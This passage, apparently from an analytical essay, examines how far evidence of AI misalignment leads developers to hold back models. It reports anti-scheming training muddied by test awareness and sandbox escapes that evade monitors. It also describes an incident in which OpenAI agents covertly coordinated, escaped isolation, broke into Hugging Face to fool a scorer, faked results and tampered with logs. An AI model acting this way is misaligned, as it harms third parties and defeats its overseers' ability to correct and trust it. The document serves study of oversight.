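The training clearly had an effect, but it may have removed the tendency to scheme or taught the models to scheme more carefully, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two look the same from the outside. Suppose that before seeing the results, a rival thought there was a 60% chance that such training removes the tendency, a 20% chance that it teaches concealment and a 20% chance that it has no effect. The results rule out no effect, which raises the chance of removal to 75% and the chance of concealment to 25%.

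The trained models also became more aware that they were being tested, and ordinary training for capability had the same effect. To find out whether this awareness affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they added them. So test awareness causes some of the good behaviour, and we should expect more covert actions in realistic situations that the models do not recognise as tests.

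Test awareness would have to increase greatly to explain the whole improvement. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and the training changed only how often it recognises one. The share of tests that o3 failed to recognise would then have had to shrink to about a thirtieth of its earlier level, for example from 60% to 2%. OpenAI suggests only that awareness could explain some of the fall in covert action.

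A separate test used conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, in which a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. The training reduced deception there from 31.4% to 14.2%, much less than the thirtyfold fall. This could be because part of that fall disappears when a situation looks less like a test. But the researchers also measured deception differently in these conversations, and OpenAI does not fully understand why the results differ.

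A rival could reasonably conclude that the method reduces covert behaviour in situations like the tests, and probably to some extent elsewhere, but it could not rule out that the trained models scheme. It also could not have repeated the most informative experiment on these models, because Apollo needed special access to their hidden reasoning to run it.

### Better scores from a more suspicious model

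The same problem affects the strongest public models of late 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. In one alignment test, Anthropic put the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what it can reach, with deliberately weakened barriers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

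Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

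A lower rate of misbehaviour suggests better alignment if the model would behave the same way outside the test. The more often the model suspects it is being tested, the less safe that assumption is, and the weaker the score is as evidence of alignment. Suspicion alone could even account for the lower rate.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 92% of the sandbox scenarios, all its misbehaviour must have come from the 8% it took to be real. It would have misbehaved in 39% of those, the same as Mythos 5's overall rate. If it suspected a test in only 43% of scenarios, it would have misbehaved in about 5% of the rest, which would still be a large improvement over Mythos 5.

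There is some evidence for each of these figures. AISI's 96% is above the 92% at which the improvement vanishes, but AISI used different scenarios, and a model that considers whether it is in a test may not change its behaviour. The 43% comes from Anthropic's audit, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post by a critic on the forum LessWrong. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic's investigators found strong signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. This measure is closer to what an outsider needs, though it also comes from different scenarios.

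The critic's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how common test awareness is but says almost nothing about how much better or worse it makes the model behave. Experiments could help measure this effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to reduce its test-aware behaviour, and its answers moved closer to those it gives in normal use. If Mythos 5.2 still misbehaved in only about 3% of scenarios after such a change, the score would be much more reassuring. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

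A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model mistook a real developer's software repository for part of the exercise, submitted malicious code to it and used fake accounts to press for approval. Nobody approved the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs.

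In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a model's belief that nothing is real would excuse anything it did in a test.

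Newer models misbehaved far less in both organisations' follow-up tests. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI and Apollo faced the same ambiguity a year earlier, but here the developer and the outside tester favour different explanations for the improvement.

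### How much monitors can still see

OpenAI and Apollo investigated their models' motives by reading their reasoning, and OpenAI warned at the time that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning is hard to read. In December 2026, AISI reported that this kind of evidence is weakening. It studied monitorability, which is how well monitors can catch a particular system misbehaving. A typical monitor is another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning.

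AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. Bowman's 2025 claim that detection was tractable depended on models not becoming much better at unwritten reasoning, a condition that no longer holds.

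Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The experiment does not show how often models hide their reasoning without being asked.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps.

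Since the researchers told the model to escape, these results do not show that Mythos 5.2 would try to escape without being told to. They do make a clean monitoring record weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose the prior risk of misalignment is 20%, every misaligned model makes one escape attempt, and aligned models make none. If the monitor misses 15% of attempts, a clean record lowers the risk to 3.6%. If it misses 45%, the risk falls only to 10%. In the two-developer model, both developers gain by deploying together at a risk of 3.6%, but they would be better off holding back at 10%.

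Developers report similar trends. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and in one test the model wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Some agents had also tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but they reasoned about this openly, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

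AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse without intervention, and other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The probes in *Telling FIBS* might eventually partly replace it, but their best results came from models in which the researchers had planted hidden goals.

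### A low risk that depends on limited capabilities

Anthropic relies on more than tests to argue that its models pose little risk. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it has, safeguards are still somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. To support the second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way it trained the current models and its alignment assessment.

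Four kinds of evidence are better than one, but they are not fully independent. If Anthropic's tests cannot reveal a certain kind of flaw, they would have missed it in earlier models too, and part of the reassuring track record would be worthless as evidence. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would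 have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

An auditor can accept the conclusion that a model poses little risk while doubting the methods behind it, because the model may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if it is misaligned. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is misaligned and a 1% chance that a misaligned model with its abilities could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.2%. If a more capable successor raises the 1% to 50%, the risk becomes 10%, although nobody has learned anything new about alignment. The low-risk verdict therefore stops holding as capabilities grow. It is also of little use to a rival that has trained a stronger model by similar methods, because it doesn't show that those methods produce aligned systems.

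METR (2026) had raised related doubts seven months earlier, in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected the assessment had missed other misaligned behaviour too.

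By September, Anthropic had become less confident too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a new finding that the models were dangerous. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2.

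### From the model to its deployment

METR also wrote in March that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is available only after release, so it cannot inform the release decision.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that there is a more general gap between what model evaluations measure and how deployed systems behave. They write a deployed system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around the model, such as its instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including who uses the system, for what and under whose oversight. A test of M alone cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

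In their example, two hospitals use the same model to advise on drug interactions. One passes each question to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently in a way that matters for safety, but a test of the model's weights would give both the same score. This is an identifiability problem like the one Santos-Grueiro describes, but it arises even if the model never recognises a test.

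Vishwarupe and colleagues examined what 16 alignment benchmarks measure. None scored whether a model helps users check its answers, for instance by pointing out its uncertainties. Of the 11 benchmarks in the main study, only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches an answer.

They also tested three frontier models with four kinds of scaffolding and collected 180 transcripts. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised one model to the top score on that measure but had no effect on another, so a developer can't assume that scaffolding that worked for one model will work for the next.

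Most of these measurements concern helpfulness to users, which is only loosely related to sabotage. If a model had no harmful aims in any setting, changing its scaffolding would not introduce them, so strong enough evidence about the model could support a claim about deployment. Current tests do not provide that evidence because they cover only particular inputs and tools, whereas a developer may give the same model access to its own code and computing clusters.

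The gap can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in deployment. AISI ran its hacking exercise and its sandbox test with safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not have used the same system. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose reporting several scores, along with the test setting for each. For a rival, the important setting is often the developer's internal use of the model, which is the hardest for it to observe.

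### Who gets to see the evidence

Developers began giving outsiders more access in autumn 2026. In October, a team of six from METR started work inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and workspace and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it cannot veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will examine it privately and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

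In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR and two interpretability organisations, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements are new, and their terms can vary widely, as METR's other work that autumn shows. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. For the pre-release test of Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) had access to the model and some company information. It had much more internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

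| METR's work | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk | veto or redact it | no redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Pre-release test of Mythos 5.2 | review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Assessment of research speed | redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

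METR could still publish its main conclusions about research speed and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. It could also disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said the redactions in the research assessment removed information that could speed up other AI developers. Rivals are therefore meant to see the least, although a joint halt would depend on what they believe. Evidence about alignment may need fewer redactions than evidence about research methods, but the missing details can still matter. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than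 the public evidence suggested. A rival that read only the public version would probably have been too confident in that monitoring.

In the two-developer model, suppose B puts the risk of a shared flaw at 20%, and A's auditors use a test that catches 90% of misaligned systems and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If B fully trusts the audit, a clean result lowers its estimate to 2.6%. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that the auditors would have published a clean result whatever they found, its estimate falls only to 8.7%. Despite this distrust, B still deploys. A trusts its own audit and will deploy, so B expects to lose 0.87 by abstaining and 0.42 by deploying as well.

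A published warning would raise B's estimate to 82% in either case, because auditors who always give good news never issue one. For restraint, the most valuable term in an audit agreement may therefore be the one that prevents a developer from blocking the publication of bad news. Such a term also makes silence more suspicious, as in the economists' argument about voluntary disclosure. A developer's right to request publication delays could undermine this if a warning came out only after the model was released.

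Some critics don't think the evaluators are independent enough for these audits to work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. These problems give a rival reason to discount a clean report from METR, but they would make a critical one more convincing.

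METR does have the advantage of working with several rival developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies. A developer that has watched METR examine its systems has some basis for judging how carefully METR examines a competitor's.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, does not want outsiders to have to rely on that kind of trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, and mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents.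 Publication would also let other scientists check the evaluators' work. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but wants readers to be able to judge the risk themselves from the remaining evidence.

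## What developers did when misalignment came to light

Developers can act on anything they see in their own models, while outsiders have to judge those models from what developers publish. How developers respond when they find misbehaviour in their own models is therefore the most direct test of whether detection leads to restraint. Developers found such misbehaviour several times in 2025 and 2026. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

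### Eight weeks of missed signs

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, isolated from one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) traces it to training runs that spring. On 8 May, an agent received a task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not open. The agent kept trying, and attempted to break through a shared service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note in the same service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found notes there and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used it to reach the internet.

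OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the attack on Hugging Face:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
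- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests two days later.

By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed first and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. Another security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it realised that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July.

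OpenAI therefore recognized the problem about eight weeks after the internal team's first observation and 23 days after the first security alert. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It adds that the leaders responsible for the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

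In the dependence argument, a developer is a single observer who either can or cannot tell that a system is misaligned. At OpenAI, some employees had seen the misbehaviour, but the people who could have stopped it had not seen it. The common-knowledge problem between rivals can therefore also arise within a large developer.

As with the sandbagging model Oak, a suitable detection method existed, but nobody used it in time. The agents reasoned openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may slightly overstate the monitoring's effectiveness, because OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitors during the investigation.

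### What the agents were trying to do

Hobbhahn of Apollo told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word for the incident if it means that the agents strayed far from OpenAI's intentions, but not if it suggests that they had formed malicious aims. The behaviour counts as misalignment either way, since the agents pursued an aim their developers did not intend and did harm. It also looks more like Carlsmith's example of an employee who steals than his example of one who gives a bad presentation, because the agents' instructions specified which software flaw to use and many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

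The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. About 95% of the agents involved were running a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

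Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve by the permitted method. They worked out the answers by other means within hours, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The scorer OpenAI used did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. Others raised the same objection but dropped it when another agent told them to go ahead. A developer testing these models one at a time might have seen the objections but missed how easily other agents could overcome them.

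### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material METR reviewed came from the last week of that period. Those dates excluded the message boards of May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

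OpenAI is the public's only source on the training and the fixes. The independent evidence mostly concerns what the agents did in one week of July. A rival deciding whether its own models might have the same flaw would most want to know about the training, and a regulator about the fixes.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR reports that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of the noted redactions concerned how the main research model was trained and used. The investigators could not run experiments on that model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers.

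The evidence depended on how much access the investigators had. The original plan allowed two days on site, and for the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding. If the investigation had ended as planned, its conclusions would have rested on less than a quarter of those transcripts.

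There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found no specific case of lying but could not rule out that the model had misled it.

The records were not entirely reliable either. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained results that an agent had faked, all apparently as small tests of a technique for fooling the scorer. The faked results METR found were easy to spot, but it acknowledges that it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding unless the two refer to different records or different attempts.

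METR also discloses that it knew its findings might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this influenced its drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The concern is reasonable, since METR was there by invitation, but it gives readers some reason to suspect that the published account is gentler than it could have been.

### What OpenAI stopped

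OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using the family of research models involved, although it found one more version running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it.

A developer gives up fairly little by shelving a model it never planned to sell. OpenAI gave up more when it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes it as a pause in some aspects of training, so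 it was narrower than a full halt.

Besides the misalignment, OpenAI was responding to preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. We therefore can't tell whether the misbehaviour alone would have led OpenAI to pause training the models it meant to sell.

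The second pause followed a smaller incident. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that on 20 September an agent that should have had no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot during an information-search task. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it was again pausing training of its most advanced models. An employee added that the company had stopped all use of its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems further.

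Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, though OpenAI announced it only on 23 October. The second pause therefore lasted at most 11 days. The dates of the first pause are less certain because OpenAI's August statement gives only its length, though Kahn places it in late July.

OpenAI reacted much faster in September than it had in the summer. In the summer, it took about eight weeks after the first observation to halt any training. In September, it publicly announced a pause less than a week after the escape, even though the agent had done far less harm.

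### Containment or alignment?

The conditions for restarting mostly concerned containment, which means limiting what a model can reach whatever its aims are. During the first pause, OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its research systems, had testers try to break them, and extended its monitoring. After the second escape, it said it would resume training after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the result, which includes offline environments, several layers of isolation and attempts by the company's strongest models to break out. Reuters' account of the restart mentions no new evidence of alignment.

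The exception was the largest planned run, which OpenAI put on hold in August until it had "more evidence of alignment". But OpenAI did not say how much more evidence it needed or which tests would provide it, so outsiders could not check whether it had met the condition.

OpenAI had good reasons to concentrate on containment. Testers can try to break out of a sandbox, and every success shows them a hole they can close. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a model has harmful aims. A developer that trusts its containment can also keep training a model without knowing whether it is aligned. In practice, then, OpenAI decided which systems to hold back by whether it could contain them, rather than by whether it found them to be misaligned.

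This form of restraint depends on containment rather than on detecting misalignment, but containment also failed. The September escape came 33 days after OpenAI announced its improvements. In October, according to Reuters, METR and Redwood disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

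OpenAI adopted a more cautious default for individual runs. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't have to prove misalignment first, and the policy is practical because a pause usually stops one run briefly rather than a whole programme. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

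The rule works only if false alarms are rare. If OpenAI monitored 10,000 runs a day and wrongly raised the most serious alert on 0.1% of them, its staff would have to investigate ten false alarms a day, each with a 30-minute deadline. They might start dismissing alerts too quickly or persuade the company to raise the threshold.

### Did rivals pause too?

OpenAI's models were not the only ones to cross boundaries. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Although some AI leaders called for a coordinated slowdown, neither OpenAI's statements nor the press reports on its pauses mention a rival that responded by stopping training. Anthropic released new Mythos models in the autumn.

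Rivals would have found it hard to join the first pause. If it began in late July, it had ended before OpenAI announced it on 18 August, although the largest run was still on hold. Rivals also learned of the October restart about three weeks after it happened. A pause that rivals hear about only afterwards can't give them the confidence that an assurance game requires.

OpenAI could benefit from pausing without its rivals' cooperation, because its own agents were attacking other organisations and its own network, and stopping them removed that danger. In the two-developer model, a developer also benefits from pausing alone when each system has its own flaw, but not when rivals share the flaw. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was referring to this wider problem when he told Axios that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

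### Four smaller decisions

In 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4 to test. Apollo advised against releasing that version, either publicly or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests. It attributed much of the behaviour to the model being too willing to follow harmful instructions, and discovered that it had accidentally left out some training data meant to prevent this. After training the model further, Anthropic judged the problem largely solved and in May released a later version instead of the one Apollo had tested. This resembles MacDermott's proposal to discard a model that fails and try again.

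A month earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and they were right. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other measurements looked good, and users in trials liked the update, so it went ahead. People complained almost immediately, and about three days after the release OpenAI began restoring the previous version. It later said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

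OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes another pause in the internal use of a model, one trained to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI suspended access after employees saw kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then restored limited access.

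By contrast, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, even though Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had produced. Selected organisations were given access for defensive work. The evidence of the model's ability was easy to check, because when a model finds a serious flaw in a widely used program, the program's maker can confirm that the flaw is real.

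| Case | First noticed by | When the developer acted | What it stopped | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 snapshot, 2025 | Anthropic and Apollo | before release | release of that version | retraining |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | expert testers, then users | about three days after release | the update | return to the previous version |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | an internal OpenAI team | about eight weeks after the first observation | the test, the research model, two weeks of other training | better containment and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
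| September escape, 2026 | OpenAI | within five days | training and use of its most capable models | gap closed, further security tests |
| Long-running model | OpenAI employees | during internal use | internal access | new tests, training and monitoring |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 (no misalignment needed) | Anthropic | before release | general release | access limited to selected organisations |

In all five cases of misbehaviour, the developer eventually stopped something. Even if these were independent cases chosen at random, five out of five would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with developers holding back only 55% of the time. But the cases are not independent, since four come from one company, and they are not a random sample, since a case is more likely to become known if the developer publicly paused or withdrew something than if it saw a problem and carried on.

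The list of known incidents also keeps growing. According to Kahn, OpenAI acknowledged dozens more after July, some involving government websites. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes one that outside researchers uncovered. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Apparently, nobody recognised most of this activity while it was happening, so we can learn little from it about how OpenAI responds to misalignment it knows about, but more about how often misalignment gets no response because nobody has noticed it.

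The cases also don't show whether developers would exercise restraint if it meant a major setback. Apart from the hold on its largest run, the longest training pause OpenAI reported was two weeks, and every developer had something to try next. None had to choose between releasing a model it knew was misaligned and giving up a year's lead.

### Fixing causes or patching symptoms

Shah expected researchers to fix the cause of an early failure instead of patching the symptom. OpenAI's first response was a patch. In early July it removed the credentials the agents had been using, blocked the routes it had identified and rebuilt the service. This wiped the message board as a side effect, but the agents had a new one within about two days.

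After the break-in, OpenAI looked for causes. It identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour:

- cheating to obtain rewards
- persisting with tasks that seemed impossible
- communicating without permission
- adopting goals from other agents

It also found that training had encouraged some of this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Over the course of one of the research model's training runs, such intrusive probing became more common and unauthorised messages between agents became more serious.

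The test itself also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Removing impossible tasks would be a sensible repair to the test and would have prevented much of the trouble, but it would not have fixed the misalignment, because the models would have been just as willing to cheat.

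OpenAI is now going further by adding graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward it for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. It also trains models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. These changes address the cause if the fault was that training rewarded success by any means. This supports Shah's expectation that developers would at least try to do so.

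It is less clear whether they succeeded. In OpenAI's most striking result, its models became more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test when it used the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. This changed what Vishwarupe and colleagues call the scaffolding but left the models' weights unchanged. The September escape is also hard to interpret, because if the model had received little of the new training, its escape would not be evidence about whether the training works.

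OpenAI and the blogger thezvi differ on what caused the long-running model's misalignment. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Training one to remember them better kept it aligned for longer, and OpenAI reports that improvements on tests built from real incidents carried over to actual use. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praised the company for pausing and for publishing the details, but objected that developers now expect their models to be misaligned and respond only when this interferes with a planned deployment. On this view, the basic fault is that the models will get around restrictions to complete a task, and better memory only makes that fault appear less often.

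Better memory would fix a model that breaks rules because it has forgotten them, but it would do little for one that remembers the rules and breaks them anyway. The Hugging Face transcripts contain clear examples of the second problem, since agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it. The critic's diagnosis therefore fits better, at least in that incident.

Training a model on tests built from past failures also makes its good scores on those tests weaker evidence of alignment, as MacDermott's argument implies. OpenAI says it is developing general techniques because future incidents may not resemble this one, but only tests it had kept out of training could show that its techniques are general.

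### What kind of evidence makes people stop

In 2025, before joining the METR investigation, Greenblatt argued that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to be legible. Suppose an interpretability tool indicates that a model is scheming, but the model has never been caught doing anything wrong. Executives would have to accept a costly delay because of a technical measurement that few people understand and that sometimes gives false alarms. Anyone who wanted to release the model could find reasons to doubt the measurement. A record of the model sabotaging its overseers would be much harder to dismiss.

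OpenAI's response partly fits this argument. An attack on another company finally stopped training, and nobody needed a theory of AI cognition to understand it. But people still have to recognise what behaviour means, even if it may be easier to understand than a probe's output. The evidence from May and June was also behavioural, yet responders who saw agents communicating through a service meant for something else let the test continue. They seem to have treated this as a security problem with one service, and OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its traditional categories of safety and security incidents.

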